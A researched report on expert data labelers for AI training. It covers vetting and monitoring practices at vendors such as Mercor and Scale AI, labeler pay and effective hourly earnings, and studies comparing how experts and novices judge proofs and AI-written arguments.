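By 2026 many specialists were writing rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Unlike a step label, which applies to only one solution, a rubric can be used to grade many answers, and a language model can do the grading. According to Contrary Research, about 100 experts helped write rubrics for the 200 cases in the first version of APEX, Mercor's test of AI on professional tasks, with an average of 29 criteria per case. Dzieza also found people writing "reasoning traces", in which they explain every step they took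 to reach a model answer. These traces give developers step-by-step human reasoning without anyone having to judge an AI's steps.

The work can run out as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that the job was writing rubrics for questions the model couldn't yet answer. Late in 2025 such questions became hard to find, and output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and when they spoke the linguist had been out of work for five months. Platforms were then asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes being hired and dropped on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

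These stories show that demand for experts moves between fields faster than the experts can, not that it fell overall, since Mercor's revenue was growing quickly over the same period. Labelers who have just learned a difficult set of guidelines may therefore be gone when a buyer of step labels starts the next batch.

### What each check can establish

Mercor's process is the best documented. Contrary Research describes it, apparently mainly from company materials, and workers Dzieza interviewed confirm parts of it.

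Candidates create a profile and apply for a listed role. In Mercor's early days, language models read the résumés. A degree in algebraic geometry is some evidence that a candidate can follow a proof in that field, but it doesn't show that they can find an error in someone else's reasoning. An unchecked résumé may also be false, and Mercor has outside firms run background checks only after it selects someone for a project.

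**AI-led interview.** A voice agent interviews each candidate on video for 20 minutes, asking about the résumé and following up on the answers. One worker told Dzieza that the agent, called Melvin, seemed to have read hers and asked specific questions about it. The interview can expose candidates who know nothing about their claimed subject, but it also favors fluent speakers, and a good proof checker may not be one. It lasts less than a quarter of the average time it took to mark one Hard2Verify solution.

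Mercor lets candidates retake its interview up to three times. If attempts are independent and one pass is enough, someone with a 30% chance of passing each time has about a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴). Mercor reuses a successful assessment for other compatible roles, so a lucky pass can count more than once. Contrary Research says better vetting leads to better placements, but gives no figure for how well interview results predict the accuracy of later work.

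Mercor contractors have to verify their identity through a company called Persona before starting work. This can establish that a real person holds the account, but it doesn't test whether that person understands mathematics. A single check also can't show who uses the account a month later.

**Qualification test.** Only a test on the task itself measures the skill the buyer is paying for. The DeepMind and OpenAI tests from the previous section worked this way, and some Mercor roles include a written exercise in which candidates analyze an AI's response against a rubric. Even a good test is fairly imprecise. If a candidate gets 27 of 30 items right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 73% to 98%. The result also applies only to problems like those in the test, so a vendor that tests candidates on calculus learns little about how well they will do on olympiad combinatorics.

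Vendors need gold labels to score a candidate's test, but in advanced fields the people who can write them are the people the vendors are trying to recruit. If a candidate takes the test at home with a chatbot open, the score may partly reflect the chatbot's ability.

Other contractors usually review finished work. They can catch slips and skipped instructions, but they were recruited through the same process as the first labeler and may miss the same errors. Contrary Research describes Mercor learning which annotators "produce the highest-agreement labels" and using this to match people to projects. Measuring agreement will identify careless workers, but on a hard problem it could also count against the only labeler who noticed an error.

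Managers may not be able to settle such disputes. Lawyers, scientists and other professionals complained to Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions, and one worker said they had asked for guidance and received a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment". Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many worker complaints came from people who expected a full-time job when they had signed up for project work, which answers the complaints about job insecurity but not those about instructions.

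### Where vetting has failed

The best-documented failure is at Scale AI, which was supposed to staff a program called "Bulba Experts" with authorities in the relevant fields. The program produced training data for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with material described in internal documents as spam. Futurism, summarizing documents that the business magazine Inc. had obtained, reports that the spam included gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT.

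Scale disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the article was full of inaccuracies and that the company had ways to catch and remove spam before delivering data to clients (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). Both accounts could be true. The leaked documents are good evidence that unqualified people got into an expert program, but not that their work reached Google. Scale has an obvious interest in saying that it didn't. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli goes much further and accuses Scale of defrauding Meta, but he relies on leaked documents about the same expert programs, so his essay mostly adds interpretation, not new evidence.

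Vetting sometimes fails because the person doing the work isn't the one who passed the checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in American and European accounts on training platforms. In one version, the account's owner hires someone in another country, usually in the Global South, to do the tasks, and the two split the pay. AlgorithmWatch followed a Facebook post to a WhatsApp group named after Remotasks, another Scale platform, and found no sign that the group was officially connected to the platform. The hidden worker may well be competent, but the education and test scores the vendor has on file for the account belong to someone else.

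A former Mercor employee told Gazetteer SF that a 23-year-old manager in charge of a project requiring PhD-level computer science had his father do most of the work. The father was apparently an expert, so the allegation is of favoritism and skipped vetting, not incompetent work. Mercor accused the manager of embezzlement over payments to his relatives and fired him. He declined to comment. Hagberg said the founders hadn't known about the manager's practice of paying contractors through Venmo and recording the payments as bonuses, but the former employee called it an open secret.

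A vendor can also vet people properly and then assign them work outside their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating answers by Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic could no longer skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. New rules told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. If a dataset keeps the rating but drops the note, its users can't tell a layperson's guess about a proof from an informed judgment.

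All the vendors forbid contractors to use AI to do the work, but vendor employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to prevent it. One retail expert, under pressure to work faster, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a question they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

Cheating of this kind would be harder to spot in step labeling, because a reviewer may recognize a chatbot's writing in a paragraph but not in a click that marks step 7 as incorrect. If the labeler's chatbot shares a weakness with the model being trained, it will mislabel the steps where the developer most needs accurate human judgment. Hidden questions with known correct labels can catch the cheating only if the chatbot gets them wrong.

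### Monitoring software and the noyb complaints

Vendors monitor labelers while they work, in addition to checking their labels. Some Mercor contractors have to install a program called Insightful, which tracks their time to the second and prompts them to confirm that they are working if they go a few minutes without typing. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI.

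Time-tracking software is poorly suited to checking mathematics because it counts ten minutes spent working through an inequality on paper as idle time, but counts copying verdicts from a chatbot on a phone as work. People also switch it off. The retail expert did so before turning to chatbots, and a television writer did so to read instructions without the time being recorded.

Scale monitors contractors' screens on some Outlier projects. Popular AI (2026) examined the company's August 2026 notice in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The notice allows Scale to capture an image about once a minute and sometimes video. The images and video may show other tabs or personal messages. Scale normally deletes images after seven days and video after 90. Automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases, a single image can be enough. Contractors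 can refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under European data protection law: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Its partners included DiPLab, a Paris-based research group that studies platform work. The complaints allege that:

- up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, including some from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook;
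- contractors have to send Persona identity documents and video of their faces, and repeat the check without being told why;
- four contractors asked for their personal data and got no answer.

Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) gives further details from a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. The tracking allegedly records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

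Scale rejected the allegations the next day. According to Popular AI, the company told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. It said verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate pay. It also said that contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves and that it doesn't sell their personal data. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November.

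Scale's defense is stronger for some of these practices than for others. The trade in accounts gives it a reason to check faces more than once, and screenshots could reveal a labeler pasting from a chatbot. A tracker from TikTok or Facebook seems unlikely to help with either problem. Outlier states in its privacy policy that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which is unrelated to whether a label is correct.

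## What are the labelers paid?

Hourly rates for marking reasoning steps are almost unknown, apart from the $20 minimum for the schoolteachers on Prolific, so one has to infer pay from similar work, such as rating chatbot answers, writing hard problems or reviewing other people's proofs. That work pays from under $2 to $1,000 an hour.

The figures also differ in reliability. Most are advertised rates, often given as "up to" a maximum. Vendors' claims about typical pay also serve to recruit workers. Workers' reports come from small groups who chose to share their pay. Contracts and payslips would be better evidence, but they rarely become public.

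### From general rating to law and medicine

General raters are the lowest-paid labelers in the United States. Data workers there reported a median wage of $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, puts entry-level work at $12 to $25 an hour, mid-level work at $25 to $53 and expert work at $75 to $200 or more. These are the company's estimates for early 2026, based on job sites and its own openings. Step labeling could be mid-level or expert work, because Mercor counts checking data on "science topics" as mid-level and evaluating answers in advanced mathematics as expert.

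Advertised rates for mathematics and science are mostly near the lower end of Mercor's expert range. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily comparison by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $90 an hour in early December 2026 for mathematics and STEM roles open to US residents. *Math AI training jobs*, from the vendor Mindrift, describes work close to step labeling and says applicants have the core skill if they can "identify a flawed proof". Its title gives a rate of up to $90 an hour for mathematicians, but the rate for a mathematics expert who knows Python is up to $76. For the work in *STEM AI Training*, Mindrift requires at least a master's degree and prefers a doctorate.

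Rare specialties pay more. Recruiters advertised $170 an hour for experts in condensed-matter physics, up to $120 for software engineers and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Scale's platform Outlier offered much less, listing work for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP.

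Licensed professionals and people from finance earn the most. Surge AI's median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance is $300 an hour. In Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, 23 physicians reported their pay for this kind of work. The median was $170 an hour, and the range was $100 to $420. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to Bloomberg reporting repeated in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. The highest offer on record is up to $1,000 an hour, which Surge AI advertised for startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

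The advertisements therefore offer less for a doctorate in mathematics than for a law license. The most likely explanation is that lawyers can earn more elsewhere. A vendor hiring lawyers has to compete with their billing rates, while a vendor hiring mathematicians often has to compete only with a graduate student's stipend.

EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's reported average pay as $110 an hour in October 2026, up from about $85 a year earlier. The average could have risen without anyone getting a raise if Mercor hired more lawyers and fewer video taggers.

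Pay is far lower in poorer countries. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from Medellín, Colombia, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. *Exploitation of data workers*, by the faith-based investor coalition ICCR, reports that many platform workers in less developed economies earn as little as $2 an hour, counting unpaid time. Time reported in 2023 that the contractor Sama paid some people in Kenya a take-home wage as low as $1.32 an hour to read toxic text for OpenAI, a figure Stanford Social Innovation Review repeats. None of this was mathematical work. A mathematician in Nairobi may earn much more than these workers but much less than a mathematician in Boston, but nobody has published a comparison.

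| Work | Where | Hourly pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and similar data work | US | $15 median | reported by workers, 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Entry-level labeling | mainly US | $12–25 | company estimate, early 2026 | Mercor |
| Biology, Malay or coding in Spanish at Outlier | not stated | $30–50 | advertised, 2025 | Dawn |
| Mathematics with Python | not stated | up to $76 | advertised | Mindrift |
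| Mathematics and STEM | open to US residents | $90 median | advertised, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed-matter physics | not stated | $170 | advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Medicine | not stated | $170 median | reported by 23 physicians | Mozibox |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI | open to US residents | $300 median | advertised, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights law | not stated | $400 | advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
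| Platform work | poorer countries | as little as $2 | estimate, including unpaid time | ICCR |

Workers sometimes report higher pay than the advertisements offer. A researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research center, found that people with doctorates in richer countries earned 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour for specialized tasks. The finding is based on ten interviews, and the researcher says such tasks are rare and hard to get.

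### How far to trust the December 2026 rate card

AITraining.jobs checks the public job boards of AI training platforms every hour and calculates each platform's median advertised rate over 28 days, here November 7 to December 4. It separates roles open to US residents from the rest, because a platform that hires mostly in low-wage countries would otherwise seem to pay poorly. In law, medicine and finance, the highest-paying platform advertised 12.5 times as much as the lowest-paying one for roles open to US residents, and 25 times as much across all countries.

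For mathematics and STEM roles open to US residents, AfterQuery advertised a median of $114 an hour, IXO $105, Alignerr $100, micro1 $90, Handshake $75 and Invisible $37. The highest rate is about three times the lowest. This gap is smaller than usual for this market, where the best-paying platform typically offers 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

Part of the pay gap may reflect differences in difficulty, since "Math & STEM" could cover both a doctoral mathematician checking proofs and a student checking high-school chemistry. Some science pay is also missing from the science figures, because AITraining.jobs lists *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor job at $80 to $90 an hour, under law, medicine and finance.

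Many listings also give a pay range instead of a single rate. AITraining.jobs lists a micro1 role, *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur*, at $40 to $120 an hour and compares the midpoint, $80, with the median for the role's category. If the rate card also uses midpoints, a platform that advertises this range but hires nearly everyone at $40 would appear to pay $80.

Some platforms give no rate. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) lists 350 open roles, 54 of them without an hourly rate, though some listings are more than a year old. Two roles at Turing, one of the two vendors known to have supplied step labels, appeared on the site in early December without a rate.

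AITraining.jobs also has a financial interest in the market, since it earns commissions when people sign up through some of its links and offers to find experts for AI companies. This gives it a reason to make the work look attractive, but no obvious reason to misreport a rate that anyone can look up.

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) lists an overall median of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 advertised rates across 49 platforms. The site doesn't show how many people got those jobs or how many hours they worked.

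### How $90 an hour can become $42

Effective hourly pay is what a labeler earns divided by all the hours the work takes:

effective pay = (advertised rate × paid hours) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Many labelers are not paid for qualification tests or training. Mercor tells applicants that onboarding and initial assessments can take two to three hours. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for time spent on qualification tests, and 26% said they were not paid for training. Among independent contractors, which is what expert labelers usually are, 56% said their training was unpaid. A rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it.

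Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

Some employers also cap the time they pay for. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described getting five minutes' pay for a task that took ten. On some Outlier projects, a task expires when the labeler passes the maximum time, and the whole hour goes unpaid. Pay can also depend on the result. The platform Hashlist pays engineers per accepted task, so they presumably earn nothing for a rejected one.

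In a hypothetical example, a mathematician joins a project advertised at $90 an hour and marks 12 solutions before it ends. Each solution takes 90 minutes to mark, the average for Hard2Verify, but the vendor pays for at most 75. A reviewer rejects two of the solutions, and the vendor pays nothing for those.

| Activity | Hours spent | Hours paid |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, assessment and onboarding | 2.5 | 0 |
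| Reading the guidelines | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for tasks | 4 | 0 |
| Marking ten accepted solutions | 15 | 12.5 |
| Marking two rejected solutions | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 26.5 | 12.5 |

The mathematician earns 12.5 × $90 = $1,125 for 26.5 hours of work, or about $42 an hour.

On a project with ten times as many solutions and the same start-up time, effective pay would rise slightly, to about $50 an hour. An even longer project couldn't raise it much further, because the waiting, the cap and the rejections recur with every batch. If the vendor of the short project paid for every minute of marking, including rejected work, the rate would be about $61 an hour.

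Real losses from unpaid time vary widely, and nobody has measured them for step labelers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South. They worked an average of 22.7 hours a week on the platform, and 7.8 of those hours, about a third, were unpaid. At that ratio, a $90 rate would be worth about $59.

Cancelled projects cost labelers income they had planned on, a loss that effective pay doesn't capture. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's investigation of Mercor, describes a former content marketer called Katya (a pseudonym). She dismissed an advertisement for work starting at $45 an hour as suspicious, but applied to Mercor a few weeks later, after a message invited her to. Two days after she began, the project paused, and a few days later a manager announced that it was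 over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on an apartment. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening. The introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

### Who answered the survey

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, after a trial run with union members. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and a union has an interest in publicizing poor conditions. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and many respondents were general raters. The survey is good evidence that these practices exist in the United States, weaker evidence of how common they are, and little evidence about mathematicians.

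The median of $15 an hour comes from the 137 respondents who gave a usable wage. The typical respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at that rate. Someone who also spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting would earn about $11.76 an hour.

Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are the most likely to do the calculation, so the share among all workers could be lower.

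Contractors reported a median of $20.50, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees and $21 for full-time ones. The contractor median comes from only 21 people, but it suggests that being a contractor doesn't by itself bring expert pay, even though contractors have to cover more unpaid time.

A degree didn't guarantee expert pay either. One respondent with a doctorate said the company had wanted experts in specific areas of biology but then, with one exception, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Another said everyone got "paid the same" whatever they did.

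### Pay cuts and lawsuits

In late 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour. It offered workers a new project at $16, according to *Mercor's $10B Business*, which summarizes press reports. Mercor said the change would bring "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours.

Someone who had worked 20 hours a week at $21 would need 26.25 hours at $16 to earn the same $420. The new project could therefore match a worker's earlier total pay only if it actually supplied about 31% more hours, and the worker would have to work those extra hours. One worker said that people wanted to boycott the project but couldn't afford to.

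This was general labeling work. Mathematicians have more bargaining power because fewer people can replace them, but they are also contractors on short projects, and a vendor can lower the rate with each new project.

Independent contractors in the United States have no right to the minimum wage or overtime. If a court decided that a vendor's contractors were really employees, the vendor could owe them for hours it does not pay for now.

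Workers have brought several lawsuits of this kind against Scale AI. The workers accuse the company of failing to pay them, wrongly treating them as contractors, and exposing them to traumatizing content without enough protection, according to court documents that AFP saw. The cases were still open in October 2025. Scale declined to comment on them but told AFP that it discloses its pay bands and offers at least the minimum wage in every country where it operates.

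That answer is about the rate Scale offers, so it could be true even if workers effectively earn less than the minimum. It is harder to reconcile with AFP's report that Remotasks, another Scale platform, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, called such wages "modern slavery".

Suspensions also lead to disputes. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker described a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and got their account back two years later.

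### How much the vendor keeps

Customers pay considerably more than labelers receive. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60 to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend. The remaining 30 to 40% covers recruiting, management, software and profit. A labeler's $90 would then cost the customer between $129 and $150:

90 / 0.70 ≈ 129 and 90 / 0.60 = 150

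Measured against the labeler's pay, that is a markup of 43 to 67%.

The estimate is consistent with other figures for the company. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 60 to 70% of that is between $2.0 and $2.4 million a day. Sacra cites earlier disclosures that put daily payouts above $2 million. But both sets of figures probably come from Mercor, directly or through leaks, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. An average for the whole company is also a poor guide to one mathematics project, where finding and testing people may cost more.

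Subcontracting can reduce the labeler's share further. GlobalLogic staffs some of its work for Google through at least seven other firms, according to union records that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite. If two companies in a chain each kept 30% of what they received, the labeler would get 49% of the customer's payment. Two customers could therefore pay the same price for "PhD-level" labels while the labelers earn very different wages.

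Some platforms show customers how much of their payment goes to workers and how much the platform keeps. Customers on Prolific's early marketplace paid participants directly and could see the fee, while Amazon's Mechanical Turk obscured worker pay inside its fee structure, according to Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*. In Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White argues that what participants earn and what margins companies keep matter more than headline revenue. Prolific thinks it compares well on those measures, but she is right that revenue alone doesn't show what labelers are paid.

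### Does higher pay buy better labels?

Two well-known experiments tested this on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks, often for a few cents each. A letter from legislators, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, cited an estimate that the median wage there was $1.77 an hour.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, asked people to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. They varied the pay per set and the difficulty of the sets, and let people stop whenever they liked. People who were paid more sorted more sets, but no more accurately. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid and no more motivated.

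The way people earned the money did make a difference. In a second experiment, participants solved word-search puzzles. Some earned money for each word they found, and others only for each puzzle they completed. Paying by the puzzle produced better work for less money.

For step labeling, this would suggest paying for each fully checked solution instead of for each step marked. But Mason and Watts could tell when someone had finished a puzzle because they knew which words it contained, whereas nobody knows in advance how many errors a new proof contains. A labeler who finds no errors may have checked every line or none of them.

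*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) studied bonuses for good work. When people proofread a text, a bonus for finding enough spelling mistakes improved the results if it was large enough to notice, and the exact number of mistakes required mattered little. Bonuses didn't help on transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses work only where extra effort produces better results. They also found that people on Mechanical Turk expected to lose their pay for very poor work, so even a flat payment acted partly as a reward for quality.

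Some step labeling is fairly similar to proofreading. A labeler who redoes every calculation will catch more arithmetic errors than one who skims, so a bonus for accuracy could well help. Judging other steps requires specific knowledge. A labeler who doesn't know when a limit and an integral can be swapped won't learn it by rereading the step, whatever the bonus. They might look it up, which is one reason to pay labelers for the time they spend doing so.

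A bonus for accuracy also requires gold labels, such as OpenAI's hidden checks for PRM800K, and these would be expensive to write for research-level mathematics. A bonus for agreeing with other labelers would be cheaper, but a labeler could earn less for being the only one who was right.

The most plausible benefit of high pay is that it changes who does the work, but neither experiment tested this. Mason and Watts, like Ho and colleagues, assigned different payments to people who were already on the same website. A rate of $90 an hour can attract a mathematician who would ignore an offer of $20 an hour, and keep them on the project long enough to learn the guidelines. It also attracts people who fake their credentials, so a vendor with weak vetting could raise its rates and get worse labels.

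To test directly whether higher pay makes labelers more accurate, researchers could randomly assign qualified mathematicians different rates for marking the same solutions, then compare their verdicts with gold labels. Suppose one group gets $60 an hour and the other $120. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, the researchers would need roughly 1,090 verdicts from each group. Wages alone would come to about $294,000 at 90 minutes per olympiad solution, or about $16,000 at five minutes per grade-school solution. The true cost would be higher in both cases, because verdicts from the same person aren't fully independent and more of them would be needed. An AI company could easily afford the grade-school version, but expert labelers are least necessary for problems of that kind.

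## Do experts label reasoning more accurately than non-experts?

Experts are probably more accurate on proofs and advanced science, but nobody seems to have had experts and non-experts label the same steps of a model's reasoning under the same conditions. The evidence comes from related tasks: people answering science questions, students and mathematicians judging short proofs, and experts checking AI-written arguments without any non-experts for comparison.

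### Answering questions that a web search can't settle

The best-known comparison comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the same field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts, who were specialists in a different field and could use the web freely, got 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The non-experts spent more than half an hour on each question on average, and the researchers paid bonuses for right answers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low score.

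Excluding clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards raises their score to 74%. Many later studies use only the "Diamond" subset of 198 questions, which Rein and colleagues selected because experts answered them correctly and most non-experts didn't. This selection accounts for part of the gap between experts and non-experts on that subset.

GPQA tests how well people answer questions, whereas labelers check written solutions. Checking should be easier for a non-expert because the solution already supplies the method. If a solution names a chemical reaction and balances its equation, a physicist could check the balancing but might not know whether the reaction happens at the stated temperature. A fluent wrong argument could also mislead a physicist who would otherwise have admitted to not knowing. GPQA can't show whether seeing a written solution helps non-experts more than it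 misleads them.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) could be used to compare experts with non-experts. For 191 of the Diamond questions, it includes a correct solution in numbered steps and a flawed one with the first error marked. Seventeen of the 20 people who checked and rewrote the solutions had a relevant doctorate. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with a search engine and a calculator. But Recchia and colleagues didn't test whether the errors deceived non-experts, and their 73.8% baseline for finding the errors in this set is a language model's score.

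### Students and mathematicians judging proofs

Mathematics education researchers have studied for decades how people decide whether a proof is valid. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed eight American undergraduates four student-written arguments for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, so is n. Only one of the four is a proof. The students were majoring in mathematics or mathematics education and had recently started a course on writing proofs. At first they judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly and 8 incorrectly, and were unsure about 9. After rereading the arguments and discussing them with an interviewer, they got 26 right. That is 81%, only slightly above the 75% they would have scored by rejecting all four arguments.

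The most revealing argument writes n as 3m and shows that n² is a multiple of 3. The algebra is correct, but it assumes what it should prove. Only two of the eight students rejected it at first, four accepted it, and one said they could "see it better than the rest". The students mostly noticed local faults, such as the same letter standing for two different numbers.

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber gave eight research mathematicians the same four arguments and some harder ones. Everyone who reached a verdict rejected the argument that assumes its conclusion. Seven of the eight accepted the valid proof, and the eighth objected to how it was written. They disagreed about one argument, mainly over how much a student may leave unproved. Six of them finished all four in under ten minutes, whereas one of Selden and Selden's students spent 15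 minutes on a single argument and then wrongly accepted it.

Seven of the mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they were reading and whether its assumptions were allowed. Only then did they check individual lines. Weber recorded 225 occasions on which a mathematician met a claim that could be right or wrong, which is close to step labeling:

| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
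|---|---|
| Accepted the claim at once | 122 |
| Doubted it, then accepted it | 77 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Couldn't decide | 6 |

In 48 of the 77 doubtful cases, the mathematicians reasoned from the properties of the numbers involved, but only 15 of those arguments were full proofs. In another 19 cases, they relied on examples. One mathematician judged the claim that every natural number is a power of 2 times an odd number. After trying a few small numbers, and apparently mistaking 6 for "2 cubed times 3", the mathematician decided that the claim sounded reasonable. The claim is true, but a labeler who works this way will sometimes accept a false step.

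In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England were each paid £8 to judge six short arguments. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the students did not.

One of the three arguments relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The claim is false for 9, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. All the mathematicians rejected this argument, but only 55% of the students did.

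The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, but students looked at the formulas for 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. In the argument about remainders, the mathematicians went back and forth mainly where a line depended on an unstated reason. Inglis and Alcock take this to mean that the mathematicians were looking for that reason.

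Experts' descriptions of their own methods are less reliable. Some of Weber's mathematicians said that they first read through a proof to understand the overall argument. Eye tracking at Loughborough showed no such habit. Mathematicians there had typically used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. A data vendor that wants to teach expert methods to other labelers would do better to watch experts work than to ask them how they do it.

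The samples are small, and the arguments are much shorter than an olympiad proof. Inglis and Alcock also did not score the other three arguments, because the mathematicians disagreed about them. First-year students and professors differ widely in expertise, so the comparison doesn't show how a professor would do against a master's student, which is closer to the choice a vendor faces.

### Experts checking AI-written arguments

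Recchia and colleagues tested human experts on other parts of FindTheFlaws. The last column shows the score someone would get by giving every item the more common verdict without reading it.

| Material | Labelers | Accuracy | Flawed items caught | Correct items passed | Score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | one clinician | 57.7% | 44.4% | 91.9% | 72.1% |
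| Sentences about surgery | majority of three clinicians | 91.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Sentences about law | one legal expert | 89.5% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 53.2% |
| Computer programs | programmers | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 50.1% |

On the medical exam questions, the clinicians did worse than someone who rejected every answer would have, even though they could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. But Recchia and colleagues had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and the clinicians were reading its long explanations of those wrong answers. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect different medical standards, since the exam was American and most of the clinicians practiced in Britain.

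GPT-4's explanations may also have been persuasive. One clinician answered all 319 questions and chose the same answer as GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149. Only about a fifth of GPT-4's answers across the whole set matched the answer key. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. This clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 57.6%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The warning made no significant difference to the other clinicians.

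The surgery and law results are closer to step labeling because the experts judged each sentence of an argument. But they also overstate accuracy. A sentence counted as correct or flawed only if at least two experts agreed, and the scores exclude the sentences on which experts split (20% of those about surgery). The arguments came from GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a 2026 model.

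In medicine, the two groups judged different material, so the difference between the 57.7% and 91.1% scores can't be attributed to majority voting. The programmers did best, but they could confirm a verdict by finding a test case that the program passed or failed, a check that mathematicians reading a proof seldom have.

Describing a flaw correctly was harder than noticing that one existed. The clinician who judged the exam answers described the same flaw as the reference in 34.4% of flawed cases. When an argument about a program reached the right verdict for bad reasons, the programmers' description of the flaw matched the reference 26.4% of the time. A language model decided which descriptions matched, so some mismatches may be differences in wording. Still, Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right.

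These figures show how accurate experts are, but not how much expertise helps, because no non-experts did the same tasks.

### Credentials and tested skill

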